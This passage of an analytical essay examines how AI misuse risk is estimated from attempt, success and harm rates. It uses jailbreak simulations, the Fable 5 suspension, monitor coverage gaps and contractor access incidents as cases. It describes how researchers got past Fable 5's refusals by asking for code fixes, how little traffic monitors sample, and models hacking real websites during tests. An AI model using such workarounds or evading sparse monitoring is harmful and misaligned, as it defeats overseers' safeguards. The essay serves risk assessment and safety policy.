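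The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed has the largest effect, because a multiplies everything else. Some people may start a project only because they have heard a chatbot can help. If the protected model raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the expected number of successes is 20 × 1.5%, or 0.30 a year. Subtracting the 0.10 that would have happened anyway leaves an uplift of 0.20, four times the original estimate. Even if the safeguards worked perfectly and the model gave no help, the extra 10 people would add 0.10 successes a year.

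A developer can't fix this just by choosing a high value for a. Setting a to 20 in both R(post) and R(none) gives an uplift of 20 × 0.5%, or 0.10, which is only half the true figure, because the higher number also inflates the baseline that the developer subtracts. To be conservative, the developer needs a separate, lower number of attempts for the world without the model:

U = D × (a_post × average p_post − a_none × average p_none)

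The published equations don't allow for this, but adding it would be a small change. Estimating a_post and a_none separately would be harder, because experts would have to judge how many people a product would prompt to make an attempt.

### After a universal jailbreak gets out

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards. They spread the start dates of a fixed number of attempts evenly across the simulated period, then choose a day on which someone releases a universal jailbreak. From that day, the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through a project keep their progress. The simulation finds the point on the unprotected curve that matches their current chance of success and moves them forward from there at the unprotected pace.

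Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk rises after launch and levels off. After the jailbreak, it rises again and levels off at a higher level. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The safety case gives the developer one month to respond by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access, so the developer can act before the risk crosses the threshold. The risk takes months to rise because a novice needs weeks or months to turn answers into damage. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge.

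The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or spacing of attempts. Its pseudo-code draws every starting date before a run begins, so a jailbreak can't prompt anyone to start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff worked on the safety case, appears less sure. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the same work, AISI expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow during deployment. Both could be right if the newcomers were all just curious and none began a serious project, but that is a strong assumption.

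Computer security offers an inexact precedent. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks ever (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*). Like a universal jailbreak, the leak removed the hardest step for everyone at once. But two attacks are a small sample, and Halstead and Righetti attribute recent major worm attacks to states, which can act faster than the novices in the safety case.

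How much new attempts matter depends on how quickly they succeed. In the next invented example, projects normally take four months, and the chance of success rises evenly from 1.5% to 4% with the share of the project that falls after the jailbreak. The table shows each month's uplift in successes as an annual rate. In the first case, attempts stay at 10 a year, and in the other two they jump to 30 a year on the day of the release.

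| Months since the jailbreak | Attempts stay at 10 | Attempts triple, newcomers take four months | Attempts triple, newcomers take one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

*All figures invented.*

Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 0.50 successes a year. If the number of attempts is fixed, the developer could leave the jailbreak unrepaired indefinitely and the risk would stay below the threshold. If the number of attempts triples and the newcomers take as long as everyone else, the risk crosses the threshold after four months, with no warning in the earlier figures. If the newcomers finish in a month, perhaps because they already had the equipment and lacked only the answers, the risk crosses it just as the developer's one-month response time ends. The assumption about the number of attempts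 therefore affects the eventual level of risk more reliably than it affects the length of the delay. A developer that repairs the jailbreak within days stays below the threshold in all three cases.

### Feedback from success to attempts

People also learn about a jailbreak from others who have used it successfully, so the success rate can itself drive the attempt rate. Suppose 1,000 people try a jailbreak on their own initiative, and each success leads to an average of b further attempts by friends and followers. If the success rate is p, the total number of attempts is

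1,000 × (1 + bp + (bp)² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − bp),

as long as bp is less than 1. With invented values of b = 1.5 and p = 60%, bp is 0.9 and there are 10,000 attempts, of which 6,000 succeed. If the developer halves the success rate to 30%, bp falls to 0.45 and there are about 1,800 attempts, of which about 550 succeed. The product formula, with the attempt rate held at its old level, would predict 3,000 successes, more than five times too many. The formula is still correct as an account of what happened in each case. It fails as a forecast because the developer changed one rate and assumed that the other would stay where it was.

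If bp is 1 or more, each round of users recruits a round at least as large, and the jailbreak keeps spreading until no interested people are left or the developer fixes the vulnerability. Small improvements in safeguards could then make a large difference.

A lower success rate can also increase the number of attempts, because persistent attackers try more times. Curious users probably drop an attack that rarely works, while committed ones repeat it. The total number of attempts could therefore fall sharply while the number made by dangerous people rises, which is another reason to estimate the groups separately.

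People's ability to carry out an attack also affects their willingness to try. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Better security has since made such attacks much harder. Few individuals attempt them today, but Halstead and Righetti conclude that many would try again if AI lowered the barrier. On that view, an attempt rate measured while an attack is difficult is a poor guide to the rate once it becomes easy.

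### Later models of AI misuse

Clymer and colleagues call their work a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally better than having no model. They advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that making every estimate pessimistic risks "crying wolf" and burdening developers unnecessarily. Their method is hardest to apply when a few requests can do serious damage, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent.

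The safety case also depends on the claim that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices. The model would leave out the capable and malicious group, which caused all the harm in the two-group example. A developer would have to show by other means that its product gives such people no meaningful help.

Later models cover more skilled attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the same formula to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states:

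yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can tempt more people to attack and help each of them attack more often. Splitting attempts into two factors lets experts estimate these effects separately. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve certain benchmark tasks. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates.

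Estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, so an analyst who tracked only the chance of success would have missed much of it. In some scenarios, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

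The researchers also draw all the factors in each simulated run from a single expert, because mixing experts' estimates can distort the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance. The first expects 0.1 successes and the second 10, for an average of about 5. Averaging the attack counts and success rates first gives 55 attacks at 5.5%, or about 3 successes.

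Their models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around the protections of even the leading models. For the future, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should multiply only the increase in successes caused by AI, because attackers without access still attack. In the earlier case with 0.10 successes a year without AI and 0.40 with an unprotected model, if 20% of attackers get access, the total is 0.10 + 20% × 0.30, or 0.16. Multiplying the whole 0.40 by 20% gives 0.08, which is wrong because it is lower than the rate without AI.

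If attackers differ in skill, using a single access probability for all of them would also repeat the mistake in the two-group example. When Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters about worms, respondents thought safeguards would mainly hold back less skilled attackers, and that sophisticated ones could probably get around them.

The models also can't represent feedback within the year. Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks, in which arrows show which factors influence which, because, they explain, simple tree diagrams of an attack handle feedback and shared causes poorly. The arrows can't form a loop, so a rise in the chance of success can't increase the number of attackers in the model unless the experts have already allowed for this in their estimate of that number. The researchers do ask experts to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated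 attackers, and they note that attacks that succeed more often may draw in more people.

One way to test a multiplied estimate is to compare it with a direct estimate of the overall risk. Halstead and Righetti built a model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, and also asked their respondents for the overall risk. They compared a baseline with a scenario in which freely downloadable AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop exploits powerful enough to drive a worm like WannaCry after three months of full-time work. In the model, the extra expected damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the direct estimates, the risk rose by about three to five times.

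The two methods gave broadly similar estimates of the risk, which is some reassurance that the multiplication did not go badly wrong. But the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering, so their direct estimates were not independent of its reasoning. Each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level hackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results only as a guide to the order of magnitude. They ran the survey before Anthropic released information about Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and they now think the respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach the scenario's level, 2029 and 2031, are too late.

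## How mixing up the rates inflates risk or hides it

The estimates so far have used all three rates, even where one of them was a guess. Public arguments about AI risk often use only one. People who have only a success rate tend to overestimate the danger, and people who have only a count of attempts tend to underestimate it. Each group can reach its conclusion by a short, plausible argument whose premises are sometimes true.

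### From a test result to common harm

The inflating argument has three premises:

1. The attack works in tests.
2. Tests resemble real use.
3. A failure is a harm.

High success and harm rates don't show that harm is common, because they don't measure how many people try the attack. If an attack always worked and always did harm, but only two people a year tried it, once each, there would be two cases a year. People often use the size of the user base as the number of attempts, but that counts everyone who could try the attack, not just those who do.

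The premises can also be false. An attack may only seem to work in tests, because the judge counts anything except a refusal as a success or because some of the "harmful" requests are harmless. Tests resemble real use most closely when anyone can paste in the attack and the developer can't patch the model or ban the user, as with an open model on the attacker's own computer. They resemble it least when experts took weeks to find the attack and the developer bans people after a few tries. A failure is a harm when the output itself does the damage, as with a sexual image of a real person, but usually isn't when the answer repeats what a search engine would have found.

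The argument lacks only a count of attempts when applied to a freely downloadable image generator with a well-known jailbreak. But when it is applied to a company's chatbot and a question about weapons, each premise may be partly false, and the errors multiply. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 people each tried an attack that had worked 60% of the time for a red team. Someone who trusted the argument would expect 600 harmful cases. Only 265 people succeeded before the patch, and at a harm rate of 1%, about 3 of them got usable help. The argument overstates the harm by a factor of about 200, although the red team's figure was accurate.

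People who make the argument can reply that one success can be enough. In an invented example, a weakness leads to an average of 0.05 harmful cases a year, each of them a deadly epidemic. The chance of an epidemic would be about 5% each year and about 40% over ten years, which hardly anyone would accept. Also, only one person has to discover a jailbreak, since everyone else can copy it.

The reply is sound for harms of that size, but it replaces the claim that harm is common with the claim that harm is rare and terrible. The new claim needs more evidence about the harm rate, because somebody has to show that a single success could supply what an attacker lacks. A person who needs several hundred correct answers to build a weapon gains little from one. Without that evidence, the reply becomes a rule that one success of any kind is too many. That rule would keep every model off the market if,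 as Anthropic suspects, no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how much weight to give a single reported success. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

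Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past them. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore had to disable the models for everyone. Anthropic later added that it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had a script sending Fable 5 a message every minute. It stopped getting answers just before 10 pm.

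Export controls usually restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

#### What the jailbreak yielded

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws, read the Amazon report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, describes the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps,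 into scripts that tested the fixes.

In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It later added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since people usually test a security fix by trying the attack it should stop.

#### What each side argued

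The government gave no details of its concern in the directive, and Anthropic says it had been offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government's public case was therefore about the success rate. It claimed that a reliable party had got past the safeguards of a model with dangerous abilities.

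Anthropic acknowledged that the jailbreak had narrowly succeeded but disputed how much harm it could do. When it tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. If a person could get the same output from a weaker model without a jailbreak, the jailbreak provided almost no uplift.

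In Moussouris's view, the model had worked as intended, so the right number of failures was zero. Programmers routinely ask a model to fix code and write tests for the result, and she considers this the most valuable thing AI can do for defence. Willison quotes her telling *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter calling for the model's release, though she notes that the signatories she knew of had not read the paper.

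| Rate | Claims | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Moussouris: defenders make such requests every day | Neither side published a count of malicious attempts |
| Success rate | Government: a trusted partner bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic: yes, but narrowly. Moussouris: the model worked as intended | Descriptions of the Amazon report by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Harm rate | Anthropic: weaker models give the same help | Anthropic's own comparison, and Moussouris's reading of the report |

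An attempt count would have been hard to interpret. If every request to repair code counts as an attempt, there may have been hundreds of thousands in three days, nearly all from people doing their jobs.

#### The case for the government

Anthropic compared the models only on the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to use. Those flaws were easy, so any model that finds easy flaws will match Fable 5 on them. Someone who asked Fable 5 to repair a more difficult program might have received a list of flaws that no weaker model could find. The list would help a defender patch the program and an attacker break into unpatched copies of it. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but an official who had to decide within days could not easily check this. The company's first statement had also left out the exploit code.

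Jailbreaks sometimes become broader, too. According to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Officials who had seen this could reasonably doubt that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow.

Some critics questioned whether national security was the real reason for the restrictions. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about such models. The motive doesn't affect how much the jailbreak could have helped an attacker.

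Showing that weaker models match the easy results settles the harm rate only for those results. Testers could have narrowed the dispute by picking flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, then applying the Amazon technique to Fable 5. If Fable 5 had found them, the government would have had evidence of uplift, and if it had not, Anthropic's claim would have been much stronger.

#### What the fix changed

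The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also began working with other companies to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity.

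Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both findings concern the success rate. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. On Anthropic's own evidence, the fix cut the technique's success rate to almost zero but left an attacker about as well off as before. It would have reduced harm only if the technique also enabled something Opus 4.8 can't do, which Anthropic denies.

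The fix made defenders' work harder, as Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable 5 was offline. She may overstate the second point, since she gives no figures on what attackers did in June. Still, the shutdown could have prevented only the harm that Fable 5 made possible and those other models did not.

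### From a quiet log to a small risk

The complacent argument also has three premises:

1. Developers see few attempts.
2. Developers detect the attempts that people make.
3. Tomorrow will be like today.

A handful of attempts is a small risk only if each success does limited damage. Concluding that the risk is small therefore also requires a premise about severity, which is missing here.

Developers who say they see few attempts are usually right about their logs, but the claim can mislead when the logs cover a short period or a small group. For example, if 1 person in 100,000 is dangerous (an invented rate), a service with 50,000 users has a 61% chance of having no dangerous users, so its developer would learn little from seeing no attempts.

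How many attempts developers detect depends on how much traffic they monitor and how well the detector recognises attempts. Flags give a biased count even when a detector covers all traffic, and detectors often cover only a small share. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that an automated monitor reads a quarter of the high-impact actions taken by common coding agents in its internal traffic, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings because of cyber incidents involving its models, and according to rud.is, all of those incidents occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If requests are sampled at random at that rate, a model would have to send about 350 suspicious requests before the monitor had an even chance of reading one.

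In those incidents, models misbehaved without anyone attacking, but detection works the same way for attackers. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI. A month earlier, Anthropic could have honestly reported that it had seen no incidents.

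A measured attack success rate can go out of date within weeks. CNAS reports that by January 2026 red teams had made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's new classifier design, over more than 1,700 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. In February AISI developed a stronger automated attack method, and in April it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. The January result was accurate for the attackers of that time, but it may not hold against newer methods.

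A similar assumption affects Anthropic's estimate of how likely a state or other well-funded group is to develop and use a new kind of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives each such group a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and the high ends give 1 in 500. For ten groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes.

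He objects that the chance of an attempt depends on the chance of success, because large states would try much more often if they expected to succeed. The same feedback from success to attempts makes the product formula unreliable as a forecast.

#### Attackers go where success is easy

The main objection to removing safeguards because nobody attempts misuse is that the lack of attempts may result from those safeguards and from easier alternatives. Suppose 100 criminals can each get what they want from model A after 40 days of work or from model B after one day. They will all use model B, and the developer of model A will see no attempts. If that developer decides that nobody wants to misuse its model and cuts the safeguards until an attack takes half a day, all 100 will switch to model A.

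Real attackers may already behave like this, which would fit the misuse cases that Anthropic found on its more lightly protected models. The reply works less well for forecasting any particular attack, because attackers have to know where success is easy. A weakness that nobody has publicised may go unused for a long time.

The absence of known incidents can also be good evidence that an attack is difficult. Anthropic considered whether outsiders could take over its internal agents, some of which run without biological classifiers, by planting hidden instructions in material the agents read. According to rud.is, it argues that anyone who could do this reliably would have an easier way to profit, by making the agents do ordinary computing work for free. No large operation of that kind is known, so the barriers are probably high. This inference is stronger than one from a log that records no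 attempts, because many people would want the free computing, and large-scale theft of it would probably show up in somebody's bills. Few people want a biological weapon, and someone asking careful questions about one may leave no comparable trace.

### The contractors without classifiers

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers chat with its models and rate the answers to help train later models. In May 2025 it began protecting its strongest models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms these workers used. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. The gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quoted the report.

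A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so a request that should have raised a flag left no record and never reached a reviewer. These platforms produced no flags for eleven months, and they would have produced none whatever the contractors had asked.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the contractors' messages in the old conversations and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from red-teamers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-team transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate ends.

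#### What the low count shows about attempts

In one respect, the review is better evidence about attempts than an ordinary flag count, because Sonnet 5 searched the messages themselves and no classifier had blocked anyone beforehand. Among the 50,000 people, few seem to have asked openly for dangerous biological help. Even if each of the 62 transcripts came from a different person with bad intentions, those people would be about 0.12% of the group.

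But the group was unusual because its members were paid to do assigned tasks, and most of them probably did not know the classifiers were off. Someone planning an attack would have had to get hired first. Anthropic concedes that this was probably possible, because many vendors could not have screened out even a person with modest skills. It adds that a red-teaming job would have been enough to get access.

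That admission matters for the 378 red-team transcripts, because asking dangerous questions was part of the job. A real attacker doing that job would have produced transcripts that looked like everyone else's, and staff read only 30 of the 378. If one of the 378 had come from an attacker, the sample had an 8% chance of including it. If 34 had, the sample still had about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all.

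The count is also hard to extend to the public. By the rule of thumb for zero successes, finding no dangerous people among 50,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6 in 100,000. Even if contractors were a fair sample of users, that could mean up to 18,000 dangerous people on a service with 300 million users (an invented figure). People did make attempts elsewhere in the same period. WDBO (2026) reports that Anthropic's September threat report describes people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

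#### Why it says little about success or harm

Sonnet 5 read what people asked, so the review counted requests. To measure the success rate, reviewers would also need to know how often the model answered. With the classifiers off, the model's training to refuse was the only safeguard, and a person who asked cleverly may have had a high chance of success. The attempt rate can stay low while the success rate is high, as long as nobody with bad intentions notices how often attempts succeed.

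Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, by its reasoning, serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that repeated use is more dangerous, but he argues that a person who lacks one particular step might need only one answer. Someone could also have spread a long project across many brief sessions, since the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months. Anthropic itself says that requests that look harmless one at a time can form a dangerous sequence, and gives this as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. Reviewers could have missed such a sequence if they read the flagged transcripts one at a time.

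A second incident on the same platforms suggests what can happen once people do notice an opening. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. They could reach one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, also without biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the contractors wanted help with weapons, and worries more that someone used the access to copy the model's abilities into another model. Whatever their purpose, the contractors looked for a stronger model than the one they had been given.

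Anthropic raised its risk rating even though its review had found no clear misuse. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, it rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It now says that the risk in February was low, one step higher, and explains that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. The evidence on attempts was reassuring, but Anthropic had less reason to believe that it would detect attempts.

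## Which rate a safety decision needs

Reading more of the contractors' transcripts would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating, because the doubt was about detection. People who have to act on a weakness rarely know all three rates, so they must choose which one to measure next. The most useful one is the rate whose plausible values could lead to different decisions. If a developer would do the same thing whether 100 or 10,000 people a year tried an attack, it can measure something other than the attempt rate.

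### A break-even case

A developer can often apply the rule without knowing the attempt rate, by working out how many attempts it could accept. Rearranging the product formula gives

limit on attempts per year = tolerance / (success rate × harm rate),

where the tolerance is the largest number of harmful cases a year that the developer will accept. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 cases a year, or one a century. The attack succeeds 50% of the time, and 1 success in 10,000 gives someone usable uplift. The limit is then 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.0001), or 200 attempts a year. Safeguards that cut the success rate to 5% raise the limit to 2,000. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

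The developer now only has to judge whether the real number of attempts is above or below the limit. If experts expect between 300 and 1,500 attempts a year, the product stays within the tolerance only with the safeguards. If they expect between 10 and 50, it is acceptable with or without them. If they can only narrow it to between 100 and 100,000, better safeguards won't settle the question, and the developer should find out more about attempts.

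The harm rate is usually the least certain of the three, and the limit moves with it.

| Success rate | Harm rate 1 in 100,000 | Harm rate 1 in 10,000 | Harm rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 attempts | 200 attempts | 20 attempts |
| 5% | 20,000 attempts | 2,000 attempts | 200 attempts |

*All figures invented.*

A developer that knows the harm rate only to within a factor of 100 can't tell whether its limit with safeguards is 200 or 20,000. It would learn more from an uplift trial than from another month of red-teaming.

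Real safeguards can produce reductions of this size. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. With the invented tolerance and harm rate, that reduction would raise the limit from about 116 attempts a year to about 2,270.

But a higher limit on attempts doesn't necessarily mean that the developer can accept more attackers, because persistent attackers make more attempts when the success rate is lower. If 100 people each keep trying until the attack works once, they make about 200 attempts at a 50% success rate and about 2,000 at 5%. Each total equals the limit for its success rate, and both lead to 100 successes, so the safeguards have only delayed the attackers. Safeguards reduce harm only if people give up, lose their accounts or run out of time, so a developer that relies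 on the 2,000 figure also needs evidence on how long attackers persist.

The tolerance is a judgment about how much harm to accept, not a measurement. A limit of one case a century might suit an attack that could kill thousands of people, but it would be absurdly strict for scam letters. Developers have not agreed on a tolerance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the matters the Forum's members are still working on, and adds that settling them requires public discussion.

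### Five decisions

#### Patching a found attack

When a red team reports a jailbreak, the developer already knows that it works. If a patch has no downside, the developer should apply it without further measurement. Patches usually have a downside, though, often because the new filter also blocks harmless requests. The harm rate then matters most, and the easiest way to start estimating it is to check whether a weaker model or an ordinary tool gives the same output.

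A developer who can't fix every reported attack at once also needs the attempt rate to decide which to fix first. In a hypothetical example, attack X works 80% of the time and people use it 10 times a month, while attack Y works 20% of the time and people use it 5,000 times a month. If 1 in 10,000 successes of either attack leads to harm, X leads to 0.0008 harmful cases a month and Y to 0.1, or 125 times as many. An engineer who sorted the reports by success rate would fix X first. That could still be the right order if X were about to become public, so the developer needs to forecast attempts as well as count them.

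Outsiders who report jailbreaks have little influence over this order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to them but dispute how severe a finding is, decide on their own when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

#### Releasing a model with safeguards

Before release there are no attempts to count, but the developer can still ask whether the model could give anyone meaningful uplift if its safeguards failed completely. If it clearly could not, no plausible success rate would change the decision. If the developer can't rule out uplift, the success rate under sustained effort is the most useful thing to measure, because it is uncertain, it can be tested before release, and a high rate would justify a delay.

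A safety decision still depends on a forecast of the attempt rate. A developer confident of fewer than 50 serious attempts a year can accept weaker safeguards than one that expects 5,000. But releasing the model can itself increase attempts, so a developer should set its forecast well above the current rate.

#### Suspending a released model

An official who considers suspending a model usually has a demonstrated jailbreak and a rough idea of the cost to users. What remains uncertain is how much harm would occur before the developer could repair the weakness. Suppose people make 2,000 attempts a year and half of them succeed. A suspension of 18 days prevents about 100 attempts and 50 successes. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that averts 0.005 harmful cases, which would hardly justify cutting off millions of users. At 1 in 100 it averts 0.5 cases, which might. (Again, the figures are invented.)

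The attempt rate could also change the answer, but nobody can measure it well within a few days. Testers can send the same requests to other models in an afternoon, but they also have to include harder requests than those in the original report, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. If the harm takes months to develop and the developer can repair the weakness within the month that Clymer and colleagues' safety case allows, leaving the model running does little harm.

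#### Sizing a monitoring team

Reviewers of flagged conversations spend most of their time on innocent ones, so the size of the team depends mainly on the false-flag rate. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 100,989 conversations in a month, of which 990 were real attempts. If reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and another hour on each real attempt, and work 120 hours a month, the developer needs about 78 of them.

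If the number of attempts doubles, the team needs about 9 more reviewers. If the false-flag rate doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 69 more. A manager deciding how many people to hire therefore needs a precise false-flag rate more than a precise attempt rate. The success rate and the harm rate hardly affect the headcount, though they do affect how quickly someone should read each flag.

#### Reporting to the public

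Members of the public make different decisions, so no single published rate is enough for all of them. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how often the model fails under the attacks it is likely to face. A legislator considering a new law needs to know roughly how many people try to misuse such models and what they gain.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how the unit affects what a reader can conclude. For chemical and biological misuse, it reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026 the chemical figures were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These per-attempt rates suit a reader worried about casual users. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would break Neon's safeguards about 59% of the time and Astra's about 19%. The true 15-attempt rates could be higher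 or lower, but iAfrica reports that the tracker found these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

Only the developer can supply the attempt count the legislator needs. The developer should also report how much traffic it searched and how.

### Three views of what matters most

People who argue about jailbreaks often disagree about which rate deserves attention before they disagree about any particular model.

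#### The security view

On the security view, a developer should assume that a determined attacker will try and should measure how much effort it takes to succeed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the cost of breaking them, and Davies and his colleagues at AISI similarly measure effort in hours of skilled work.

The best argument for this view is that a developer can measure how hard its safeguards are to break, and strengthen them, before anyone tries to misuse the model. It cannot know in advance how many people will try, and a log that shows few attempts may only mean that attackers are using a model that is easier to break.

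This view needs a measure of cost, because every model fails if the only test is whether someone could break it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Somebody therefore has to decide how much effort breaking a model should take. FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It covers techniques that are already public and that other leading developers defend against. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* calls the standard "deliberately modest". It is a reasonable test of diligence, but it doesn't settle whether a cost above $14,200 is high enough, and the answer surely depends on whether the attacker is a student or a government.

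The main objection is that effort alone can't rank weaknesses by importance. A jailbreak that costs $58 and yields crude insults would rank as worse than one that costs $20,000 and yields a working weapon design. FAR.AI avoids the most obvious cases by testing only dangerous subjects. Its ranking is also limited because attackers can switch models. If a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58, then doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 protects people only from things that Fable 5 can do and Grok 4.5 can't. Identifying those things requires comparing the models' uplift.

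#### The expected-harm view

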